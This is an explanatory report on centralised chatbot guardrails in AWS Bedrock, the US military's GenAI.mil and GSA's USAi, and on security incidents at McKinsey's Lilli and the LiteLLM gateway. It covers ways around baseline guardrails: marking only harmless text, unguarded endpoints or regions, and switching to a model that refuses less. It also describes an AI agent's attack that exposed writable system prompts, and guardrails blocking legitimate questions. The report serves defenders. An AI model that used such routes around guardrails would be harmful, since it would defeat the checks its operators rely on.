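| Public bot | Mask bank account numbers | None | Block investment advice |
| IT bot | Mask bank account numbers | None | None |

Each bot follows all the rules in its row. If a customer asks the public bot why a payment failed, it answers with the account number masked. If she asks whether to move her savings into shares, it refuses. The HR bot may give advice to an employee who asks whether to put her pension into shares, because the investment rule covers only the public bot. The bank would have to decide whether that difference is justified.

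If two guardrails contain the same control, the stricter setting applies, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview. A department can therefore use its own guardrails to tighten the baseline but not to loosen it. Suppose the baseline masks bank account numbers. If the public bot's developers block any answer that contains one, the bot blocks the answer, because blocking is stricter than masking. If they allow the numbers, the baseline still masks them.

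The same rule can block legitimate questions inside a department. If HR adds a sick-leave bot to its cloud account, the bot inherits the block on medical details and may refuse to answer an employee who asks how long she can stay home after surgery. The bot's developers can't loosen the rule in their own requests, but HR's administrators can remove the rule from the account and attach it only to the bots that need it.

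That flexibility also makes account-level rules easier to undo. Sonrai Security notes that anyone in the cloud account who has permission to change or delete the enforcement setting can remove the account-level rule, while removing the company-wide guardrail requires access to the management account. Turbot's software monitors for such changes, and in the company's own test it restored a deleted setting in about 30 seconds.

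### What a second guardrail adds

Suppose a first guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and misses 10% of harmful ones. A second wrongly blocks 2% and misses 20%. False positives accumulate as they do in Splunk's example of five filters, but a harmful message gets through only if both guardrails miss it. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

harmless messages blocked = 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%

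harmful messages missed = 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

Adding the second guardrail raises false positives by less than two percentage points and, if the two guardrails' errors are independent, cuts misses from 10% to 2%. But the errors may not be independent. If the second guardrail misses every message that the first one misses, plus some others, misses stay at 10%.

| How the two guardrails' errors overlap | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
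|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3% | 0% |
| By chance (independent) | 2.98% | 2% |
| As much as possible | 2% | 10% |

How much the two guardrails overlap hardly affects the number of false positives, but it almost entirely determines the benefit of adding the second. The bank can be fairly sure that a second guardrail will annoy more users, but it would have to test both on the same harmful messages to know whether the second catches any that the first misses.

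Two Bedrock guardrails that check for the same thing probably overlap a great deal, because both rely on AWS's models. If the baseline and the HR bot's guardrail both contain the prompt-injection filter, an attack that the underlying model misclassifies as an ordinary question will probably pass both. If the two filters differ only in strength, together they block only what the stricter one would block alone. AWS says in its launch notice that its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content, so at least 12% gets through, and a second set of the same filters may miss much of it too.

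Checks that work differently are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. For example, software that looks for the fixed format of a bank account number may catch one that a trained model missed, and the model may recognise a number that a customer wrote out in words.

The bank's three rules look for different things, so none of them catches what another misses. The filter for medical details, for example, won't catch an account number that got past the baseline. But false positives from all three still add up.

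If the leave bot in the Singapore example received 10,000 messages, ten of them harmful, adding the second guardrail would catch only 0.8 more harmful messages on average and block about 198 more harmless ones, even if the two guardrails' errors were independent. That might be acceptable for a bot that can move money, but it is hard to justify for one that explains holiday rules.

### Checking everything or only marked text

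Guardrails cost money and take time, and part of a prompt may already have been checked. Bedrock lets a bot's software mark the parts of a prompt that need checking, and central staff decide whether the baseline uses those marks. *Comprehensive* checking inspects everything, while *selective* checking inspects only the marked parts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes comprehensive checking as the safer default and recommends selective checking only for companies that trust their developers to mark the right text.

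The HR bot's developers might mark the employee's question but not the passages from the leave policy. This would make the check cheaper and keep it from blocking a prompt just because the policy mentions sexual harassment. But the check on the prompt won't find an instruction hidden in those passages.

With selective checking, Bedrock inspects only the marked parts of a user message, or the whole message if nothing is marked. It skips an unmarked system prompt. A developer who marks one harmless sentence in a long message therefore gets less checking than one who marks nothing. Sonrai Security warns that users with direct access to a model could bypass the baseline by marking only harmless text.

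Comprehensive checking is better for a baseline, which is meant to protect bots even when their developers make mistakes. It is also Bedrock's default. Selective checking may be reasonable for the system prompt alone, as in AWS's sample policy, if developers write that prompt and users can't change it.

### Where the baseline doesn't reach

If the bank's marketing team sends requests directly to OpenAI or Google, Bedrock never receives them, so the baseline can't apply. AWS offers a separate function, ApplyGuardrail, that checks text for models outside Bedrock, but the team's developers have to call it. The bank could solve this with a gateway like Uber's that calls the function for every bot.

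Bedrock also has a gap between its two *endpoints*, the addresses to which software sends requests. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists guardrails as available on bedrock-runtime but not on bedrock-mantle. Developers may want features that bedrock-mantle has, such as built-in web search, so a team could lose the baseline without meaning to. In August 2026 AWS recommended bedrock-runtime but still fully supported bedrock-mantle. The bank can close the gap with an access rule that forbids bedrock-mantle.

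The bank also has to set up the baseline separately in each *region*, a group of data centres in one part of the world. If it does so in two American regions and a developer uses a Canadian one, the bot gets no company-wide guardrail. Sonrai Security recommends disabling Bedrock in every region without a baseline. It tested such a rule, which blocked its request to a Canadian region.

Central staff can exclude particular models from the baseline, and they need to exclude embedding models, which don't support guardrails. According to AWS's preview documentation, enforcing a guardrail on one would cause an error. AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models. Excluding a model that writes answers is riskier, because it removes the baseline from every bot that uses the model. Developers might switch to that model because it produces fewer refusals.

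Bedrock's company-wide guardrails don't support *automated reasoning* checks, which compare an answer with rules written as formal logic, for example to test whether a stated leave allowance follows from the company's policy. Developers who want these checks have to add them themselves. Content filters also can't determine which actions an agent may take. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 AWS announced a separate product, Greenlight, to keep agents within set limits.

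### How one wrong identifier can stop every bot

The policy identifies the guardrail by a string of letters and numbers. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that if this identifier is wrong or malformed, all Bedrock requests from the affected cloud accounts will fail. If the bank applied the policy to all its accounts, one typing error in the identifier would stop the HR, IT and public bots at the same time.

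Each bot also needs permission to use the company-wide guardrail. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* explains that Bedrock refuses model requests from any caller without it. The company-wide guardrail's checks count towards each department's usage limits, so a busy bot could reach the limit because central staff added a guardrail.

In these cases Bedrock blocks requests instead of letting them through unchecked. AWS advises customers to try a policy on a few cloud accounts first and to monitor alerts about invalid policies.

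Alerts and error messages may not reveal every mistake. If an administrator enters the valid identifier of an old test guardrail with no filters, the bots will presumably keep working without protection. The bank should also send each bot a message that the baseline is meant to block, as Sonrai Security did in its blueberry pie test.

### When a department needs a looser rule

The bank's fraud team traces account numbers across suspicious payments, so masking the numbers makes its bot nearly useless. The team can't fix this with its own guardrail because the stricter of the two settings applies. Only the management account or an administrator with delegated authority can change the company-wide policy, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*.

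Central staff can attach different policies to different cloud accounts. They could give the fraud team a guardrail that keeps the bank's other filters but doesn't mask account numbers. The exception would cover every bot in the team's cloud account, so the fraud bot should have its own cloud account.

When two *policies* conflict, the less strict setting can take effect. AWS's *Inheritance operators* explains that a department's policy can, by default, overwrite settings from the company-wide policy. This allows the fraud team's exception, but it can also remove protection by accident.

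An administrator who wants to enforce HR's medical rule centrally might write a policy for HR's cloud account that names a guardrail with only the medical filter, expecting Bedrock to add it to the baseline. If her policy fills in the same setting as the bank's policy, it replaces the baseline guardrail, and the HR bot stops masking account numbers. AWS's worked examples show overwriting with labels for tracking costs, but Bedrock policies follow the same syntax. AWS recommends checking the *effective policy*, the combined result for a cloud account, after every change.

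Central staff can prevent such accidents by locking a setting, but they have to write the lock by hand because AWS's visual editor doesn't support it. A department's policy can't undo the lock, so the fraud team's exception would then require changing the bank's main policy. This seems worth the trouble for most banks, because an administrator is less likely to make an exception by mistake if she has to edit the policy that covers everyone.

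A smaller baseline would need fewer exceptions. Sonrai Security argues that filters for harmful content and personal data often need different settings for different applications, so its sample baseline contains only a medium-strength prompt-injection filter. That might be too little for a bank, because a department that forgot to add its own personal-data filter could expose customers' account numbers.

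The fraud team may not need an exception. Its software could replace each account number with its own placeholder, as Uber's redactor does with names. The bot could still tell when two payments came from the same account, and the fraud team could keep the same baseline as everyone else.

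## Separate and shared chatbots in the US government

Amazon's baseline suits an organisation whose central staff already control every department's cloud account. The US government had less central control when it started building chatbots. The armed services began building their own in 2024, and in December 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) launched a shared platform, GenAI.mil, alongside them. Civilian agencies can use a different shared platform, USAi, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and common services for the government.

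### What the armed services built first

| Tool | Run by | Purpose | After GenAI.mil arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | General chatbot for unclassified work | Air Force phased it out |
| CamoGPT | Army | Answers from Army doctrine and training material | Army kept it for research |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army | Access to many commercial models | Army kept it |
| Ask Hamilton | Coast Guard | Answers from Coast Guard documents | Still in development in July 2026 |

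The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024, according to Perez, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk. The Army began work on CamoGPT the same year. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* reports that thousands of people used CamoGPT daily and that it could handle some classified information. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* describes a team of three service members and five contractors. One of the team's aims was to build a language model for the Army that would recognise its acronyms and base recommendations on its doctrine.

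In May 2025 the Army launched the Workspace, supplied by a contractor called Ask Sage. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* gives the contract a ceiling of $49 million over five years. The article's full title suggests that the Workspace generated the text. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had become popular because the Army had no service-wide platform, and that it returned to being a research tool after the Workspace launched. The Army had therefore done some consolidation of its own before GenAI.mil existed.

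In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Ask Sage another $10 million to offer the Workspace to combatant commands and key Pentagon offices, Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). Six months later the Pentagon launched its own platform, which did much the same job.

The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security but works on the Defense Department's networks. In June 2025 it stopped its members from using commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT for work and offered three federal tools instead (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*). Its own project, Ask Hamilton, was a narrower chatbot meant to help marine inspectors find the relevant rule when checking a ship. Inspectors work from a large body of law and have to carry much of it with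 them.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, Defense Department staff saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that people in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there. Security training usually teaches staff to distrust such links, so this was an awkward way to introduce a secure platform. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cleared up the confusion with a memo telling everyone to log in and use AI every day.

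GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. By early February 2026, five of the six armed services had adopted GenAI.mil as their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Air Force and Space Force moved to it while phasing out NIPRGPT, and the Navy made it mandatory.

The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its default generative AI platform in January. Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, reports that commands now need approval to build or buy separate AI tools, so that a central authority can check that the tools are secure, work with other systems and don't duplicate existing ones. Marines may still use other approved systems for their authorised purposes. The rule is sensible because it requires a command to explain why it needs another chatbot, while allowing for cases where it does.

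The Army is one of the five adopters, but it kept both CamoGPT and the Workspace. The Coast Guard was the sixth service. Its *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025), a December 2025 order to all personnel, added GenAI.mil to a list that already included NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Homeland Security's DHSChat. The order also approved Microsoft's Copilot Chat, giving members five chatbots to choose from. By July 2026 the list had shrunk to GenAI.mil, DHSChat and Copilot Chat. Ask Hamilton was still "coming soon", according to MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026).

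In September 2026 a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them almost every day. About 80,000 had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). One day after that article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total to date, so Mazol may have used an older total, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

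### Which chatbots were duplicates?

A general-purpose chatbot drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about uploaded files. The Air Force and the Marine Corps have little need for separate software to do this. Closing one such chatbot leaves one fewer login, set of filters and monitoring system to maintain.

Judging roughly from CamoGPT's team, three services might each keep eight people working on a general chatbot. Closing two of the chatbots would then free 16 people, a tiny share of a workforce of three million. A better reason to close them is that the department can test one set of protections more thoroughly than three, although a mistake in that set would affect everyone.

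A specialised chatbot is harder to replace. If a Coast Guard inspector asks how many life jackets a ferry must carry, a general chatbot with web access might find a rule for pleasure boats or last year's version of the right one. The Coast Guard is designing Ask Hamilton to search its own documents, fill in forms and update records in its internal systems. The inspector needs the right documents, the connections to those systems and people who keep both up to date, but the language model and the chat window could come from another supplier.

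Commander Jonathan White, who leads the Coast Guard's cloud, data and AI branch, has a similar plan. He predicts in DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI ‘Ask Hamilton’ prototype* (2026) that the tools will gradually merge. Staff would no longer have to choose between Gemini and something else, because Ask Hamilton would appear inside whatever application they were using. The Coast Guard could then keep its specialised documents without maintaining a separate chatbot for them.

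The Army's wish for its own language model is a weaker reason to keep a separate tool. An Army glossary that the common chatbot could search might solve most of the problem with acronyms, and updating a glossary is much cheaper than retraining a model. The Army now uses CamoGPT to test AI agents before deploying them more widely, which is a better reason to keep it separate. Researchers need somewhere other than a platform with 1.7 million users to try things that might fail.

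### Moving a search engine into a chatbot

The Pentagon has already merged one specialised tool into GenAI.mil: GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO (2026) announced that it would close GAMECHANGER on 26 June and move the data to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Users would get a trial version of the new search that day, and CDAO expected the full version later in the summer.

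Staff thus lost the old tool before its replacement was complete. If CDAO had run both for a few weeks, it could have asked them the same questions. One might have been which policies refer to a directive that an official is about to cancel. A search engine can list them all, while a chatbot may summarise a few and leave the official unaware of the rest. A chatbot is probably better for someone who wants to know what a policy means but doesn't know its title.

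Sharing a platform also didn't reduce the number of bots. Users of GenAI.mil can build their own agents, and Harper cites a defence official who said they had created 100,000 by April 2026. By late June, CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands". That is at least one agent for every eight of the 1.6 million people who had used the platform by then.

Many of these agents probably do similar work. If 50 units each build one to answer questions about leave, 50 people have to replace the policy document when the rules change, and some of them will forget. The agents share a login and a model, but they can still give different answers to the same question. The Marine Corps requires approval for separate tools, but that requirement may not cover an agent that someone builds inside GenAI.mil. A catalogue of approved agents would help, as long as each agent had a named owner.

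### Which data GenAI.mil may handle

GenAI.mil may handle *controlled unclassified information*, which isn't secret but must be protected by the government, such as some technical drawings. All three of its model families are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

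That clearance covers the computers that store and process the data, but a service can set stricter rules about what its members may enter. MeriTalk reports that the Marine Corps bars personally identifiable information, protected health information and classified material. For much HR work, this ban removes the chatbot's most useful function. A Marine can ask GenAI.mil how parental leave works, for example, but a personnel clerk can't upload a list of the Marines who have applied for it.

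The Coast Guard's advice is inconsistent. In its July update on MyCG, it makes DHSChat mandatory for sensitive data, such as personal details and law enforcement data. Further down the same page, it recommends GenAI.mil, DHSChat or Copilot Chat for "sensitive or law enforcement data". An officer with a suspect's passport details could follow either passage in good faith. A shared filter that recognised passport numbers could enforce the right choice, but the Coast Guard would first have to decide which passage applies.

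Mazol said the department will also bring advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. Access lists will matter even more there, because a security clearance doesn't entitle someone to read every document at that level. A chatbot that searched a secret network without checking access lists could tell a supply officer about an operation that only a few planners should know about.

### New models and a missing one

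On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil. Perez had reported months earlier that the platform already offered xAI's tools, but the August accounts contradict this. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February, nearly seven months earlier. In June, Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) still put it a few weeks away. The Pentagon spent months on security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

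Several services might have repeated those tests if they had used separate chatbots. On one platform they can share the results, but they also all wait for the same approval.

Offering several models can create inconsistency too. Each developer trains its model to refuse different things, so Gemini might refuse a request that Grok answers. Shared guardrails across the models would reduce this inconsistency, at least for requests that every service agrees a chatbot should refuse.

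The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful, but GenAI.mil still lacked Claude when the other two models arrived. A dispute with one supplier can therefore affect which models are available to everyone on a shared platform.

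### Complaints about the change

Users and outside experts criticised the speed of the December launch. They warned that data could leak and that an adversary could tamper with a model's training data. They also saw little sign of rigorous training or evaluation before Hegseth told everyone to log in. DefenseScoop found that the department was not forthcoming about how it was addressing some of these concerns.

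Officials also worried that GenAI.mil itself duplicated earlier work, because the services had already paid for chatbots approved for military data. Their concern was reasonable, since Army staff could now choose between CamoGPT, the Workspace and GenAI.mil. But keeping NIPRGPT open wouldn't have recovered the money the Air Force had spent on it. The useful comparison is between each tool's future cost and what its users would lose without it.

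Computing power is another worry. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that "we don't have the capacity" for AI in everything, and that the department should choose models of the right size for each task. A shared platform makes this easier, because one team can send simple requests to a small model. It also means half a million heavy users draw on the same computing power.

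The best argument for the change came from White, who has seen staff quickly replace unauthorised AI tools with authorised ones. That is one official's impression, but it is plausible. If a sailor would otherwise have pasted a maintenance report into a private chatbot account, even a hastily launched government platform is an improvement.

### USAi shares models but not guardrails

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free service that lets agencies try AI models "without duplicating resources", in the words of GSA's announcement. It has three parts:

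- a chatbot that gives staff access to models from several companies
- a connection through which agencies' own software can use the same models
- a console where agencies control access, compare models and track costs

*AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) adds that USAi has encryption, identity management and logging. Agencies can also run standard test suites and export the results for auditors. USAi therefore provides several of the functions that NVIDIA's teams shared.

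Guardrails are the main exception. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) reports that USAi adds no governance limits beyond those built into the models. Agencies can apply their own guardrails or rely on the vendors' controls. Singapore's PlatformAI, by contrast, includes the government's guardrail service.

FedTech's account dates from December 2025 but probably still holds. In October 2026 Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said the platform gives agencies standard designs, common usage data, and help with acquisition and testing (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, 2026). The article doesn't mention guardrails, although a short report of a talk could easily leave them out.

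Two agencies' chatbots can leak personal data at different rates even if they use the same model. Suppose each agency tests 1,000 messages that try to extract personal data, and the model reveals some in 50 cases. The first agency has added a filter that catches 45 of these, so its chatbot leaks data in 0.5% of cases. The second relies on the model alone, so its chatbot leaks data in 5%. Testing only the model would give both agencies the same result, so they would have to test their finished chatbots, including any filters, to find the difference.

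USAi also makes it easy to switch models, and for an agency that relies on built-in limits, each switch changes the guardrails too.

As in Singapore, one strict filter wouldn't suit every agency. But few agencies would want a chatbot that discloses Social Security numbers to people who have no right to see them, and GSA could offer a filter for those numbers without setting rules for anything else. Palmer complained that agencies had been "solving the same problems over and over and over again", and they will keep doing so if each has to build its own filter for personal data.

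### Take-up, charges and tests

USAi had reached more than 20 agencies by December 2025 and more than 25 by June 2026. MeriTalk reported that Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said at a conference on 11 June that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of 2026. A week later, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) gave the number as 16, citing MeriTalk. Sixty is better supported, and 16 is probably a mistake. However, the two numbers sound alike and both articles rely on a spoken remark, so a written figure from GSA would be more reliable.

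GSA's budget document called for agencies to start covering the platform's costs in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The charges appeared on its website about a month earlier. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use. Will had asked GSA for pricing details but had received none when the article appeared.

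The platform fee could affect safety. If a small agency is charged the same fee as a large one, it may buy directly from a vendor instead and lose the shared logs and tests. Small agencies are the least likely to have staff who can build replacements. A fee that rises with use would avoid this problem, though GSA would still have to cover its fixed costs.

Whitman's plan of September 2025 also included joint evaluations that GSA was preparing with NIST's AI Safety Institute and the government's cybersecurity agency. These would test how well advanced models handle unusual inputs and deliberate attacks, and whether their answers are biased. Agencies on USAi could then add these government-wide tests to their own, so dozens of agencies wouldn't each have to write the same attack questions. Press accounts of Lynch's talk in June and Palmer's in October don't mention any results.

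### What the savings figures cover

The largest published saving is the total of over $1.6 billion for OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide purchasing deals (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). This saving has little to do with either platform. A lower price for ChatGPT saves money whether an agency uses it through USAi or on its own, so the figure doesn't measure the value of sharing a platform.

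CDAO says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days", but its announcement doesn't name the tasks or explain how the time savings were measured. Palmer argues more specifically that USAi spares agencies a months-long security approval process and long trials of models that may soon be out of date. This is plausible because one approval can replace many, but an agency would still have to assess whatever it builds on USAi.

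The officials' safety claims are harder to assess. CDAO and GSA count users, prompts, agents and participating agencies in their announcements. These numbers do not show how often a chatbot disclosed a document to the wrong person, how often a filter blocked a harmless question, or whether protection improved when a service closed its own chatbot. The Air Force could have gathered some evidence on whether protection improved by running the same test questions on NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil before it closed NIPRGPT. The Army can still run such a comparison because it has kept CamoGPT and the Workspace.

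## Security failures at McKinsey's Lilli and the LiteLLM gateway

The US government has published little about how its shared chatbots fail, but two failures that became public in March 2026 are better documented. One was in Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and the other was in LiteLLM, a gateway that many organisations use to reach language models.

### What CodeWall found in Lilli

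McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and plan work for clients. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up with one employee, set an AI agent to attack Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database, the one employees were using. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack cost $20 in model time.

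Lilli's security flaws were ordinary. It had more than 200 endpoints, and 22 of them worked without a login. One of those also allowed SQL injection, because McKinsey's developers had applied the standard protection to one part of the request but not to another.

According to CodeWall, the agent could reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages
- 57,000 user accounts
- 728,000 files, or possibly just their names
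- 3.68 million passages that Lilli searched to answer questions
- 95 model configurations, including system prompts that an attacker could have changed

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability on 11 March and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

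CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts can both be true, because an attacker can learn that a database holds 46.5 million messages without reading them. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, distinguishes between data an attacker could reach, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall mostly counts what its agent could reach, while McKinsey's statement is about what somebody opened.

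That number is at least plausible. CodeWall says Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, which would come to about 30 million prompts and answers in two and a half years. The commentary objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. But Price says McKinsey's staff read and amended his post before it appeared, so large errors are less likely.

McKinsey's statement is also narrow. It covers client data but not employees' search histories, some of which CodeWall says its agent read.

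### Files or file names?

The Stack reported that Lilli had exposed 728,000 private files, and Wharton's article *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) also counts them as files, but the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names. It quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk".

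CodeWall's post fits the Financial Times' version better. It breaks the total down into PDFs, spreadsheets and other types, which requires only the file names. It also mentions download links, but CodeWall never claims to have opened a file, and it told the Financial Times that its agent had stopped trying to access them. The evidence therefore shows that the file names were exposed, but doesn't show that the contents were. Nobody outside the two companies has established whether the links would have worked.

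A list of file names can still do harm, because a title containing a client's name and the word "takeover" can reveal a possible deal even if nobody opens the file.

Separate storage also protects only the original files. Lilli's search index held copies of 3.68 million passages from documents, and CodeWall says these copies were readable. An attacker could have learned much of what the documents contained without opening the files. These may not be the same documents as the 728,000 on the list.

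### Millions of conversations in one place

Companies keep chatbot conversations so that employees can return to earlier answers and security staff can use logs like those of NVIDIA's gateway to trace a leak. But the archive becomes more valuable to a thief as it grows, and Lilli's archive held about 800 messages per account.

In Anna's company, a similar archive might contain her question about parental leave, a manager's plan for job cuts and a colleague's complaint of harassment. A shared chatbot can store all three in the same table, though no one would otherwise have filed them together.

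Deleting conversations sooner would limit the damage. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have held about a million messages if McKinsey had kept them for only 30 days, roughly 2% of the number CodeWall reported. Employees could save the few conversations they still needed.

Investigators often discover an attack months later, but they mainly need to know who opened what and when, and seldom need the text of every chat. A company can therefore delete the conversations after a month and keep a short record of access for a year or more, on a system that the chatbot's software can't alter.

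CodeWall emphasises that Lilli's messages were in plain text. To protect them from this attack, McKinsey would have had to encrypt the messages separately and keep the keys out of the attacker's reach. Encrypting the disks would not have stopped the attack, because a database decrypts its contents for any request it accepts.

LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how a guardrail could also expose secrets to people inside the company through the gateway's logs. Customers can add their own guardrails to the gateway, and if one returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM copied everything into its logs. This included any *API keys* in the request, which are passwords that software uses to call a service. An administrator who only needed to see each team's spending could then read the keys. LiteLLM fixed the fault and advised customers to restrict access to the logs and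 replace any keys that might have appeared there.

### One instruction for every user

CodeWall's most worrying claim is that its agent could change the database that held Lilli's system prompts. With that access, an attacker could have altered Lilli's answers for every consultant without releasing new software.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the prompt of Anna's HR bot saying that parental leave lasts 10 weeks instead of 16. Anna has little reason to doubt the answer, and if she asks a colleague to check, the colleague gets the same wrong number. A careless edit by an employee could cause the same problem. With separate bots, either error would stay in one department unless somebody repeated it.

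There is no evidence that anyone changed Lilli's prompts, but McKinsey's statement doesn't address the question. CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no trace in the logs. According to the commentary, this claim is too absolute because some companies record every change to a database.

The best protection is to keep prompts under separate permissions. A chatbot's software has to save new messages, but it only has to read its system prompt. If the software's account can't edit prompts, an attacker who takes it over can steal the instructions but can't rewrite them. Employees who need to change a prompt would use another account, and a second person would approve the change.

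Wharton also recommends version histories, integrity checks and a record of changes. A simple integrity check can compare the prompt in use with the approved copy every few minutes and alert someone if they differ. The company should store the approved copy and the change record elsewhere, since an attacker who can rewrite a prompt may also be able to rewrite its history. Guardrail thresholds need the same protection, because raising one to the maximum can switch off a filter for every bot that uses it.

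### Two malicious releases of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that organisations can run themselves. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that such a gateway holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems because it needs an API key for each model provider. Someone who steals these keys can run models at the company's expense and may also be able to read files the company has stored with a provider.

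On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which developers can install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's developers believe this is how they obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

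*backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces the public advisory. The malicious code collected login keys for other computers, credentials for cloud accounts and code repositories, database passwords, records of typed commands and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. It sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and installed a program that could fetch further instructions. Deleting LiteLLM wasn't enough to recover, because stolen keys work until someone replaces them.

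Many company gateways were unaffected. LiteLLM's official *image*, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, specified exact versions of its components, so it didn't pick up the malicious ones. The danger was greatest for people who installed the newest version from PyPI, sometimes without knowing it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 other packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A team could install one of these packages for another purpose and get LiteLLM with it.

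### How long were they online?

Reports of how long the compromised LiteLLM packages stayed online range from about 40 minutes to more than five hours. The most reliable figure is the 2 hours and 32 minutes given in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI's staff blocked the downloads themselves, and their figure agrees with the record kept by the engineer who raised the alarm, in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026).

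| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:58 | FutureSearch's engineer can still download 1.82.8, and emails PyPI |
| About 13:11 | PyPI blocks both versions |
| 16:00 | End of the period that LiteLLM tells customers to check |

The engineer downloaded the malicious software 79 minutes after the first upload, so LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes and the 46 minutes in FutureSearch's other article must both be too short. PyPI also says it received its first report after 79 minutes, which matches the engineer's email. The five-hour figure comes from LiteLLM's advice to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00, which includes a safety margin.

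The longer period also explains why PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads, while FutureSearch found 46,996 in 46 minutes. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so neither number is a count of victims.

An error in the times could also have hidden some victims. LiteLLM published user-written scripts that search a company's records for the malicious versions. By default, the scripts search only up to 12:44, so a company that changed only the date would have missed installations in roughly the last half hour.

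A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the engineer's laptop froze, which prompted the investigation. Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

### A flaw in one company or in thousands

McKinsey ran Lilli for itself, so the platform's flaw exposed one firm, which could fix it for all its users at once. LiteLLM's developers could remove the malicious versions from PyPI, but each customer had to find its own copies and replace its keys. Widely used software also has more people who may notice a problem. PyPI received 13 reports of the LiteLLM malware, while Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed Lilli's flaw for more than two years.

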